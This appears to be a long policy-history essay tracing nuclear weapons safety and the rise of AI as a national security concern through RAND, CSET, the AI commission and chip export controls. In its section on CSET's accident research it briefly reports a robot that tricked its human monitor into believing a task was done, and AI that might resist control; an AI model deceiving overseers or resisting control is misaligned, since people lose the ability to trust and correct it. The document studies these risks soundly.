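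Several safeguards depended on signs that a crew had dropped the bomb on purpose. For example, lanyards connected to the aircraft pulled out safety pins as the bomb left. When the B-52 tore apart, the lanyards pulled the pins on both bombs, just as they would have in an attack. The first bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through its normal arming sequence until it reached the arm/safe switch, which the crew controlled and had left at "safe". The second bomb's parachute stayed shut, so a timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned that bomb's switch to "armed" but wrecked the contacts that a detonation required.

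Sandia's analysts could fairly report that the switch on the first bomb had worked. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, later attributed the country's escape to "the failure of two wires to cross". The second bomb, which fell nearby, supports his view, since it showed that a crash could evidently move the same type of switch that had kept the first bomb from exploding. According to the National Security Archive, this type of switch had also failed in other incidents.

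### Locks against people

A permissive action link is a coded switch inside a weapon that blocks its arming circuits. In the first version, two custodians each knew half of a four-digit code, and the switch took up to two and a half minutes to open after they entered it.

Harold Agnew, a physicist at Los Alamos, promoted the device because allied forces at NATO bases had missiles and aircraft with American warheads, guarded by only a few Americans. In Italy, an American officer held one of the keys needed to launch the Jupiter missiles. The National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) quotes Congressman Chet Holifield telling colleagues in February 1961 that the Italians only had to hit the officer with a blackjack to get the key.

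All the services objected to the locks. The Joint Chiefs argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and they cared more about readiness. Sandia built the locks anyway and changed their name from "prescribed action link" to one that sounded less restrictive.

On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy ordered permissive links for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether in American or allied hands (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). The project received the highest national priority in March 1963, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. The Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964) came with a schedule of requirements running to 1966.

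Weapons that only Americans handled got coded locks later. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on those missiles until a feasibility report was ready, and the Navy's submarine missiles went without the locks for decades.

### Designs against fire and impact

The first broad survey of what engineers could do about accidents came out in February 1959, four months after Iklé's study. Carl Carlson, a young physicist at Sandia, put the chance of a spontaneous detonation, leaving out human error, at one in a hundred million. He recommended a single Pentagon policy for all hazards and regular accident reports from the armed services, which had been reluctant to provide them. He also favored a sealed, tamper-proof "wooden" bomb with as little as possible for people to adjust. But he thought a country that kept its weapons ready for use would have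 to accept some risk of an accident.

For years the weapons laboratories promised that the odds of an accidental detonation were one in a million, often without specifying what the figure covered. If it applied to each weapon each year, a stockpile of 30,000 would have about a 3 percent annual chance of an accident, rather than the one in a million it would have if the figure applied to the whole stockpile.

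Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, scattering radioactive material both times. The Strategic Air Command ended airborne alert. In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official in charge of atomic energy, issued clearer standards. The chance of an unintended detonation was to be at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million if the weapon was in an accident such as a fire or crash.

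Walske did not explain how to meet these standards, and Sandia's engineers soon found that it would be hard. A group under Stan Spray burned and crushed weapon parts. They found that charred circuit boards could carry current that intact boards blocked, and that solder melted in a fire could reconnect a broken circuit. By the early 1970s, Sandia had a design that dealt with both problems. A "strong link" keeps electricity away from the detonators unless it receives a unique signal that stray current is very unlikely to imitate. A "weak link" is a part that the firing circuit needs and that fails in a fire before the strong link can. The laboratories also had a new explosive that was very hard to set off by impact or burning.

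| | Coded locks | Designs against fire and impact |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 1958, by Iklé | 1959 in general terms, by Carlson; a workable design by the early 1970s |
| Ordered | 1962, for NATO | 1968, as a standard; in 1979 the Pentagon accepted "in principle" that certain older weapons needed changes |
| Fitted | Mid-1960s in Europe; much later elsewhere | From 1977 in new bombs; about half the stockpile by 1991 |

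### Why the safer designs took so long

Until the early 1970s, the main obstacle to safer bombs was engineering. A coded lock only has to stop a person with limited time and knowledge, whereas a safe bomb has to withstand any combination of heat, crushing and stray current. Before Spray's tests, nobody understood what those did to a circuit. Weight was also a problem. From 1968 to 1970, Sandia worked on a "supersafe" bomb that would neither explode nor spread plutonium if it fell from 40,000 feet. It would have weighed three to four times as much as most hydrogen bombs, so a B-52 could have carried fewer of them, and the Air Force never bought it.

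Proposals for new safety devices met resistance that engineering does not explain. In February 1974, Robert Peurifoy, Sandia's head of weapon development, asked the laboratory's leaders to support adding such devices to every nuclear weapon carried by aircraft. Several vice presidents objected, partly because this would imply that Sandia had been wrong for years. Glenn Fowler, a vice president who agreed with Peurifoy, signed a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission naming seven weapon systems to retire or refit. Sandia's staff took a board of burned and crushed parts to their briefings in Washington. Stevens recalled that defense officials answered with "mostly delaying actions" and that some reacted with a fury that "defied reason".

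A formal review in the mid-1970s could not establish how unsafe the weapons were. Senior officials decided that, because no accidental detonation had occurred, they could "do more studies" and wait for better weapons to replace the old ones. Iklé had warned against this inference in 1958.

In 1990 Congress asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to examine the safety of nuclear weapons. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), found that officials had known of serious problems for at least a decade without addressing them. Designers had given priority to military requirements, such as getting the most explosive power for a given weight. The program for improving old weapons had a limited budget and put new production first. Stevens describes the same priorities from inside Sandia, where managers treated the delivery dates for new weapons as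 "absolute requirements" and, as far as he knew, never missed one.

New weapons seem to have crowded out safety work, at least from 1974 on. A safer design existed, but money and attention went to weapons aimed at the Soviet Union instead. However, the Sandia vice presidents who objected were protecting a reputation, which had little to do with the Soviets, and the clean safety record would have encouraged delay in any organization. Safety work still grew over the whole period, since Sandia had no department for it until 1968, but probably more slowly than it would have if new weapons had not come first.

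The comparison with locks is suggestive but imperfect. The services resisted both locks and safer designs to protect readiness. The president and Congress overruled them on locks within four years. They could easily picture an allied soldier overpowering an American guard, and locks were also simpler devices that eased a diplomatic problem. The danger of a charred circuit board did not get comparable attention until 1990, after Sandia's directors had testified to Congress and *The Washington Post* had exposed doubts about a missile carried by SAC's bombers. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney then banned crews from loading the missile on alert aircraft in peacetime.

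### A false attack, November 1979

Accidents could also happen in the systems that watched for an attack. On the morning of November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, at SAC and at the Pentagon showed a huge Soviet missile strike. Fighters took off, missile crews prepared for possible orders, and the president's emergency command aircraft left the ground without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning computers. NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure and moved its software testing to a separate site.

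The alarm came from a realistic simulation that NORAD used to prepare for an attack, not from any Soviet action. Such an error is more dangerous when leaders feel they must respond quickly. In his 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted forces that could survive an attack and so would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm. Such forces would help both to prepare for an enemy and to prevent an accident.

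By the 1970s, better Soviet missiles had led some officials to consider launching on warning, which means firing American missiles before the incoming ones land. Iklé, then head of the government's arms control agency, told the National Security Council in December 1975 that this was "accident prone" and "dangerous". Secretary of State Henry Kissinger suggested that better controls could ensure that only the president could order a launch, but a false warning could mislead a president too. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw some advantage in looking irrational to the Soviets.

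RAND analysts had been more careful in a report that October, which the National Security Archive summarizes. They wanted the ability to launch under attack as a deterrent, but suggested that any decision to launch should depend partly on confirmed reports of warheads exploding in the United States. Under that condition, the false alarm of 1979 could not have led to a launch.

### Sagan and the clean record

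In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used cases like these to test two theories about organizations that run dangerous technology. According to high reliability theory, these organizations can be extremely safe if their leaders put safety first, add backups, train people well and learn from mistakes. According to Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory, some systems are so complicated and fast-moving that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually. On this view, backups add complexity, and people who fear blame hide errors that others could learn from.

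Sagan expected nuclear weapons to be a hard case for Perrow's theory, since there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation, but he found many near misses in the archives. One night during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm in response, and pilots headed for the runway in nuclear-armed interceptors until an officer stopped them.

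Sagan's most telling example of a dangerous backup was SAC's practice of keeping a B-52 in the air near the early-warning radar at Thule so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar. If the bomber had crashed into the base and its bombs had exploded, the radar and the bomber would both have gone silent, just as in a Soviet attack. In 1968 a B-52 on this mission did crash, onto sea ice a few miles from the base, but its bombs did not produce a nuclear explosion.

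The obvious reply is that decades of near misses have produced no accidental detonation. *A Perfect Record* (Rowan, 2015) and Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* both start from that fact but acknowledge the many close calls. A Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory study counts thirteen close calls involving accidental or unauthorized detonation. People who trust the system can argue that close calls show its layers of protection working, because at Goldsboro one switch held after the others had failed. Todd La Porte, a leading scholar of high reliability theory, complained in 1994 that Sagan had made a straw man of it. Normal accidents theory also doesn't specify when the disaster it predicts will happen, so no accident-free record could refute it.

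The argument was not new. In 1962, Goldstein and Miller wrote in *Accidental War* that readers of RAND's reports were divided between those satisfied with the military's "fail safe" techniques and those struck by some 50 known weapons failures.

The absence of any accidental nuclear detonation is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If the yearly risk had stayed constant since sealed-pit weapons arrived nearly 70 years ago, this record would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a risk above about 4 percent a year. The risk has probably fallen, because airborne alert ended and designs improved. More worryingly, Sagan asked what an accident would lead to in a crisis, when officers might mistake it for the first shot of a war. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) found that few assessments had explored this question in detail.

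### Fire damage and strategic language

Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) describes a different kind of oversight. For half a century, American planners calculated the damage from a nuclear weapon by its blast and left out fire, although a firestorm had burned much of Hiroshima. Fire from large weapons would usually destroy a considerably wider area than blast, so planners underestimated what each weapon would do and assigned more weapons than they needed.

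Eden traces the omission to the Air Force's wartime doctrine of precision bombing. Officers wanted to know whether a bomb would destroy a particular factory or bunker, so the government paid for research on blast. Planners came to see fire as unpredictable largely because few people had studied it. They argued that fire depends on weather and fuel, and that they wanted to count only damage they could be sure of. Eden cites physicists who concluded that mass fires from large weapons are predictable enough to include, because such fires create their own winds.

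Planners overlooked the fires that would have burned Soviet cities because their calculations were based on the question the Air Force had first asked. Thinking too much about the enemy does not explain the omission, since the fires would have been on enemy territory. An institution can therefore overlook a danger for reasons that a less hostile view of the world would not correct.

In "Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals" (1987), Carol Cohn described a year among strategists at a university center. They spoke of "clean bombs" and "collateral damage", and reasoned more about the survival of weapons than of people. When Cohn used ordinary English, they treated her as ignorant. Once she learned their language, she could follow their arguments but found it hard to express her own concerns in it. The closest term to "peace" was "strategic stability". Cohn observed one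 community at one time, so her account cannot show how far the language changed any decision.

Iklé, Schelling and Carlson all discussed accidents in the strategists' own language, and the military had code names for different kinds of accident, such as "Broken Arrow" and "Bent Spear". It may have been harder to ask in that language whether the weapons needed to be on alert at all. Carlson took readiness as a requirement and looked for the safest bomb that would meet it. In a 1987 history of the safety program, Sandia's Richard Brodie wrote that as long as the Pentagon saw a need for fully assembled weapons on combat-ready systems, nobody could claim to be taking every possible step to keep them safe.

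## How did advanced AI become a national security subject?

RAND hosted some of the earliest AI research. In the mid-1950s, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of RAND worked with Herbert Simon on a program that proved theorems in logic. In 1965, RAND published *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field.

Over the next fifty years the Pentagon paid for a great deal of AI research, mostly in the hope of getting useful tools. By 2016 the tools were improving quickly. That March a program from Google's DeepMind beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, years before most experts had expected it. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, was already promoting autonomous systems as a way to keep a military lead over China and Russia, and in April 2017 he set up Project Maven to sort drone video with machine learning. Andrew Marshall's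 old office, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, also ran a summer study on AI early on, which *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021) credits as a source. Because the Pentagon already saw that AI would be useful in war, outside analysts had more to add about how it could go wrong.

CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), by former Army Ranger Paul Scharre, was an early attempt to examine what would happen when autonomous weapons failed. Most of the debate about these weapons concerned whether they could obey the laws of war. Scharre assumed that they could in most conditions and studied the cases where they failed. He used Perrow's normal accidents theory, which Sagan had tested on nuclear weapons. He warned that a faulty autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until somebody stopped it or it ran out of ammunition.

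### Allen and Chan's four comparisons

In July 2017 Harvard's Belfer Center published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, by Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan. They wrote it for Jason Matheny, who directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the American intelligence services.

Allen and Chan compared four technologies that the government had already had to manage: nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological. They considered how destructive each was, how much it cost, how hard it was to build, how far its civilian and military uses overlapped, and how easily one country could monitor another's work on it. AI looked potentially both very destructive and cheap. It was also useful to almost everyone and hard to monitor. In those last two respects it was a worse problem than nuclear weapons, which need scarce materials and large plants.

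Allen and Chan drew lessons for AI from each history. After 1945, American officials seriously discussed handing atomic technology to an international body, so Allen and Chan expected AI to make governments consider equally radical ideas. From the history of aircraft, they concluded that arms races are sometimes unavoidable. Governments agreed in 1899 to ban bombing from the air, but this did not prevent air raids in the First World War. They also saw the danger of careless trade, since Britain sold jet engines to the Soviet Union after the Second World War and Soviet engineers copied them for fighters that fought in Korea. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, partly because weapons that cheap would help weaker enemies more than they helped a superpower.

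The lesson on safety is the most relevant to failures without an adversary. Allen and Chan found that safety improved in all four fields when the government created an organization responsible for it and gave that organization money, skilled people and enough authority to win bureaucratic fights. The history of nuclear weapons safety fits this finding quite well, because Sandia's engineers spent years losing such fights.

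They drew three goals for American policy from these cases: to preserve the country's technological lead, to support peaceful uses of AI, and to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The first and third can conflict, since careful testing takes time that a rival may use to catch up. Their eleven recommendations included dedicated AI safety organizations in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and research on AI systems that fail safely. They also warned that general AI and superintelligence "pose a potentially existential threat to humanity", though they called the hypotheses behind this speculative. The Washington Times (2017) reported that warning alongside the threats of robot assassins, driverless car bombs and swarms of explosive drones.

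Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), argued that AI is closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a weapon, because it improves so many other things. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI and found this objection common. She argues that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because learning why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful too. Horowitz's objection has limited force against Allen and Chan's comparison, because all four technologies they compared with AI have large civilian uses, and they treated the government's relations with private companies as a central difficulty.

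The study's influence is hard to judge. Matheny had asked for it, so his later interest in AI safety is poor evidence that Allen and Chan persuaded him. The Pentagon set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, and Allen later worked there, but its main job was to get AI into use faster, whereas the study had proposed an organization for AI safety.

### Danzig's warning to the military

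Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, was more critical of the military's habits. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he accepted that the armed forces had good reasons to want better technology than any rival, but denied that superiority was the same as security.

A technological lead protects the country by deterring people from attacking, but it cannot prevent a coding error. New technology also tends to spread soon after its invention, and the next owners may care less about safety or have less money for it. As the number of owners grows and the systems become more complicated, the systems can interact badly in more ways. Danzig therefore expected the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk of losing control, and he saw no reliable way to estimate by how much.

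Danzig used "loss of control" to refer to AI systems that nobody can shut down, ordinary accidents, sabotage, and what he called emergent effects, which appear only when the parts of a system act together. He gave the rigid mobilization plans of 1914 as an example, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe later did.

Pentagon officials usually answered such worries by promising to keep a human "in the loop" who would make the final decision on whether to fire. Danzig thought this protection was weak and getting weaker. *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), a Breaking Defense article based partly on an interview with him, explains that most officers in a modern battle see the enemy only on screens, so the person who is supposed to check the computer depends on it for information. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot missile battery misidentified a British jet as hostile. The crew did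 not override the system in time, and both men in the jet died. The Army then took its Patriots off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, and an American pilot was killed.

Danzig wanted the military to shift some of its effort from preparing for deliberate attacks to preparing for mistakes. He wanted designers to plan for failure from the start, for example by building in off switches. He also wanted the United States to work with its opponents on accident reporting and shared contingency plans, because a pathogen or computer virus that escaped in one country could harm the others. He considered this cooperation the most demanding step.

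His report also reproduced a checklist that Matheny used at IARPA before starting a new program. The six questions include how soon a rival state or a terrorist group could turn the technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret a leak, and how foreign intelligence services might misread the program. None directly addresses what would happen if the technology failed in American hands, although a question about outside critics, or "red teams", could cover it. Matheny took accidents seriously, so the gap probably reflects the usual concerns of an intelligence agency more than his own views.

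### CSET and the study of accidents

In January 2019 Matheny became the founding director of CSET. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) explains the $55 million grant that started it. The foundation cited Danzig's argument that security officials were too focused on superiority. It believed that some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents and emergent effects, and that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make them much worse. It hoped that well-informed officials would take these risks more seriously.

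Open Philanthropy's decision to fund CSET is one of the few from the period that anyone can connect to a particular think-tank report, in this case Danzig's. But Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about the report, so its staff may well have agreed with him before he published it. The foundation also saw a risk that CSET, by drawing attention to AI as a security matter, might bring on harmful regulation too early.

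Georgetown University's public announcement, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, had a different emphasis. It promised analysis of "the national security implications of emerging technologies" and mentioned ethics and new risks, but not accidents. Matheny said in it that demand for AI policy analysis had grown much faster than supply. Much of that demand concerned China, and CSET became well known for its work on Chinese researchers, Chinese investment and computer chips. By the time its funding passed $100 million, CSET had produced more than 120 reports.

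Arnold and Toner's *AI Accidents* (2021) was the center's main statement on AI failures that no adversary caused. It sorted these failures into three types, using a scheme from DeepMind's safety researchers.

A robustness failure happens when unusual inputs make a system malfunction. In one hypothetical case, an American missile defense system mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for missile launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and China's commanders order a retaliatory strike. In another, an engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a live feed, much as happened at the start of NORAD's 1979 false alarm, and an electric company's software shuts down several power plants.

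A failure of specification happens when a system works toward something slightly different from what its designers wanted. In one fictional example, managers at a chip factory tell their software to minimize unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software overheats and destroys the machines that make the chips, so the line has nothing left to package and can never have another outage. This kind of failure is close to misalignment. Arnold and Toner noted that researchers had seen milder versions many times in the laboratory, including a robot that learned to trick the person monitoring it into thinking it had done its task.

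A failure of assurance means that people cannot properly monitor or control a system while it runs. Arnold and Toner wrote that an AI system might even resist control, either by design or because it had learned to during training. Their only example was of resistance by design, in which an autopilot's stabilizing feature weakens the pilots' attempts to correct it.

They expected accidents to be more likely where competitors were pressing an organization to hurry, where the AI acted too fast for people to intervene, and where many users relied on the same model. In *How AI Could Go*, an article about their work, Toner called the military a particularly high-risk area. They proposed a shared record of accidents and near misses, a national facility for testing AI, and cooperation with other countries, possibly including China. They wrote that government and industry were spending billions of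 dollars a year on AI research, almost none of it on safety.

Congress had already acted on part of this agenda. The defense act for fiscal year 2021 called for federal research on "trustworthy AI" and required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a framework for managing AI risks. It became law six months before *AI Accidents* came out, so the brief cannot have prompted the act.

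### The National Security Commission on AI

By then, the case for treating AI as a security matter rested mostly on China. On July 20, 2017, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In September, Vladimir Putin said that whoever became the leader in AI would "rule the world". The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) cites both events at the start, and CNAS (2018) cites them too. The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2018 named AI as a key technology. Allen and Chan's study came out in the same month as the Chinese plan, so Matheny must have commissioned it earlier. Analysts were already interested in AI before the plan, but the plan gave Congress a much stronger reason to act.

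Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a defense bill in 2018. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose its members, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, led the commission, and Robert Work was his deputy. The fifteen commissioners listed in NSCAI's *Final Report* also included Matheny and senior figures from large technology companies: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google.

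These companies sold cloud computing or software to the government, or wanted to, and stood to gain if it bought more AI. That doesn't make the commission's advice wrong. Horvitz and Moore were respected AI researchers, and few people outside the companies knew as much about the technology. But a commission with these members was unlikely to conclude that the government should slow down. Its mandate also made that unlikely, because Congress had told it to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defense, according to NSCAI's *The Final Report*.

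The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) finished its work in March 2021. Its *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* said the United States was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commission's leaders regarded China as the first country since the Second World War able to challenge the technological lead on which American economic and military power depended. They therefore wanted the government to buy AI faster, train more specialists, make more chips at home and spend far more on research. They called a first $40 billion a "modest down payment", according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Inside Defense observed that the commission approached most of its findings "through the lens of competition with China". A few months later, Scharre warned in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that belief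 in a race could lead countries to cut corners on testing.

In October 2020 the Future of Life Institute and other organizations concerned with catastrophic risk praised the commission's papers on using AI against the pandemic. They urged it to take a wider view of security and make disease and other "non-traditional" threats part of its main work (Future of Life Institute, 2020).

NSCAI gave unintended failure its own chapter. In the summary, *Chapter 7*, the commissioners admitted that AI systems were often brittle at the limits of their abilities, and that it was hard to know those limits in advance. People might trust a system too much or too little. The commission considered the Pentagon's existing testing methods inadequate and called for "an entirely new type". It wanted continuous testing, monitoring of systems in use, and more research on making systems robust and their reasoning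 easier to understand. It also wanted a full-time official in charge of responsible AI at every agency critical to national security. At the time only the Defense Department had one, and elsewhere the people doing this work were mostly part-time volunteers.

The commission's main argument for all this was that commanders would not adopt AI systems that failed too often, and Congress would not pay for them. Reliability was therefore a condition for getting more AI into the armed forces, an argument that persuaded people who cared mostly about competing with China. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023), a study for the Air Force, quoted the commission's call for new testing and examined the problem.

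The same argument is less useful against misalignment. It applies best to systems that fail visibly and annoy their users, whereas a misaligned system might perform very well for a long time. The chapter's summary does not mention such a system, although better monitoring and more understandable models would help to catch one. In a short passage elsewhere in the full report, the commission acknowledged that more general forms of AI might bring new risks, and said that the government should watch their progress and make sure that such systems share human goals and values. It offered no program or budget close in scale to its plans for competing with China.

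### What became law

The commission sent Congress recommendations throughout 2020, before its final report, and several went into the defense act for 2021. Agencies had lent it staff, and NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director* describes close work with members of Congress and their aides. The commission clearly had good access, but others were also asking for most of the changes it succeeded in getting.

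| What the commission wanted | What Congress had done by the end of 2022 | Who else wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| A direct line from the Pentagon's AI center to top leaders | Put the center under the deputy secretary of defense (2021 defense act) | RAND, which told Congress in 2019 that the center lacked authority |
| Computing power and data for university researchers | Set up a task force to plan it (same act) | Stanford University academics |
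| Federal standards for trustworthy AI | Told NIST to write a risk framework (same act) | The House science committee, which had its own AI bill |
| Subsidies for chip factories in the United States | Voted about $39 billion for them (CHIPS and Science Act, 2022) | Chip companies and senators of both parties |
| A new academy to train government technologists | Passed no law | |
| A White House council on technological competition | Passed no law | |

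The two failures are informative because those ideas were the most clearly the commission's own. Its support probably helped the other four, particularly the change at the Pentagon, which few people outside defense policy cared about. The chip subsidies are the weakest case for its influence, although they involved the most money. Senators had introduced a bill in June 2020, chip companies lobbied hard for it, and pandemic shortages had shown voters that car production fell when chips ran out.

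### Where the chip controls came from

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. It also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips.

CSET had been developing the reasoning behind such controls since 2019. In papers that year and the next, its researcher Saif Khan, sometimes with colleagues, noted that the leading AI systems need large numbers of advanced chips. Only a few companies can make these chips, and they depend on machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Khan argued that if those three countries refused to sell the machines to China, it would have to keep importing its best chips, and the exporters could refuse to supply buyers who would use them for weapons or repression. In 2021 the NSCAI similarly proposed that the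 United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking and persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to withhold from China their most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon.

The resemblance is close, and several people from CSET, including Khan, had joined the Biden administration by the time it issued the rules, so some influence is likely. But the government had already been moving in this direction without them. It blocked sales of Intel processors to Chinese supercomputer centers in 2015. In 2018, before CSET existed, American officials began pressing the Dutch government to stop the sale of an advanced lithography machine to a Chinese company. In 2020 they cut the telecommunications company Huawei off from chips that foreign factories made with American technology, and the 2022 controls used a version of the same legal device.

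The final policy also went further than the think tanks had proposed. Khan's approach relied mainly on restricting equipment and would have let most chip sales continue, but the administration restricted the best chips as well. Three weeks before the rules came out, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, set aside the commission's target of staying a couple of generations ahead. He said that this was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". He was speaking at a conference held by the organization that Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work.

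CSET and the commission probably helped officials better understand which machines and chips to restrict, but there is much less reason to think they caused the decision to restrict them. In the bomber-basing case, the Air Force changed its plans after a briefing whose date is known. The public record of the chip controls has nothing as clear. Company lobbying doesn't explain the controls either, since the chip companies stood to lose sales. Nvidia had told investors in August that new license requirements could cost it $400 million in one quarter. The most important causes were probably China's military ambitions and the growing evidence that more computing power produced more capable AI.

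The Commerce Department justified the controls by citing China's military modernization, weapons programs and human rights abuses. It did not cite the risk of accidents, and the controls did not make American models safer.

### Which concerns lasted

Accidents were part of the subject from the beginning. Scharre, Allen and Chan, and Danzig all wrote about them before the commission first met. Concern about reliability lasted best, because an unreliable weapon is a bad weapon and officers could see the point of fixing it. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted a principle that people must be able to switch off deployed AI systems that behave in unintended ways. CSET also kept studying accidents, and its 2025 paper *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* used records of real incidents.

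Two other early concerns faded. Danzig had proposed that America plan for accidents together with its opponents. *AI Accidents* suggested doing this with China, but the idea had little place in policies meant to keep China behind. The warning that superintelligence might threaten humanity was prominent in 2017 but took up only a short passage in the commission's 2021 report. This was partly because no AI system in 2021 looked close to superintelligence. The commission also wanted quick action from Congress, which gave it reason to concentrate on nearer problems. Defense researchers returned to the subject when the models improved. By July 2025, RAND had published Somani, Friedman and colleagues' *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025).

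## How do these institutions influence AI policy today?

RAND began studying dangerous AI again under Jason Matheny, who became its president in July 2022. By then he had commissioned Allen and Chan's study at IARPA, founded CSET and served on the National Security Commission on AI. He came to RAND from the White House, where he had led policy on technology and national security, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) in the records of Congress.

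### From the White House to RAND

Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he hired Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's research on AI and cybersecurity and later helped design the chip export controls. Matheny used a law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed Georgetown every month. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reconstructed this arrangement from government records.

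Critics saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's money at the time, and its main backer, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in the AI company Anthropic in early 2021. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. The monthly refunds are also evidence against the claim that a donor was paying a White House official. Critics could still have a milder worry that the White House was finding its AI staff in a small circle that one donor had helped to build.

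Jeff Alstott, who became one of RAND's main authors on AI, had also worked at IARPA and then in the White House. In 1961, RAND's analysts had taken ideas they had already worked out into the Pentagon. Matheny and Alstott instead moved from government to RAND, bringing recent knowledge of which offices could act on a proposal.

In October 2023, Lazzaro (2023), summarizing a Politico investigation, reported that Open Philanthropy was also funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The same month, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several new groups, most of them linked to effective altruism, a movement that had made preventing an AI catastrophe one of its priorities. Critics in 2023 usually complained that this network drew Washington's attention toward distant existential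 risks and away from harms that were already happening.

### Who pays for the AI research

RAND had started looking for private donors before Matheny arrived. *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners* described a $400 million fundraising campaign by RAND, which had never relied much on philanthropy. Open Philanthropy began giving RAND money for AI work in April 2023. The foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their own foundation, Good Ventures, lists many of the same grants.

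| Date | Recipient | Amount | Use | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | CSET | $97 million | Nearly all of the center's funding | Washington Examiner |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Technology policy training; a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | The same, plus RAND's graduate school and a China research center | Good Ventures |
| April 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Training; the research fund | Good Ventures |
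| July 2024 | RAND | $5 million | Several initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| After July 2024 | RAND | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | The same list as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |
| Undated | RAND | $14 million | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |

The six technology gifts to RAND total $32 million, or $46 million with the biosecurity gift. That is small compared with what RAND's federal centers spend, but it matters a lot to the AI center, where donors fund much of the research.

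Unusually, RAND could spend each of the gifts at Matheny's discretion, whereas the Air Force approves the topics at its own RAND center every year. Open Philanthropy (2024) explained that it had been impressed by his work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House. The foundation was therefore trusting his judgment about which questions to study.

RAND's largest joint project on AI testing is Canary, a collaboration with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. The funding was arranged by the Audacious Project, which brings several donors together behind large proposals. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put the total at about $38 million, of which METR would get about $17 million. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) set the goal that by 2027 any new AI system could go through rigorous safety tests before its release. According to RAND's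 *Canary*, METR contributes skill in evaluating autonomous AI behavior and RAND contributes experience in policy research. RAND lists the project under AI and biotechnology, a research area whose stated aim is to prevent misuse.

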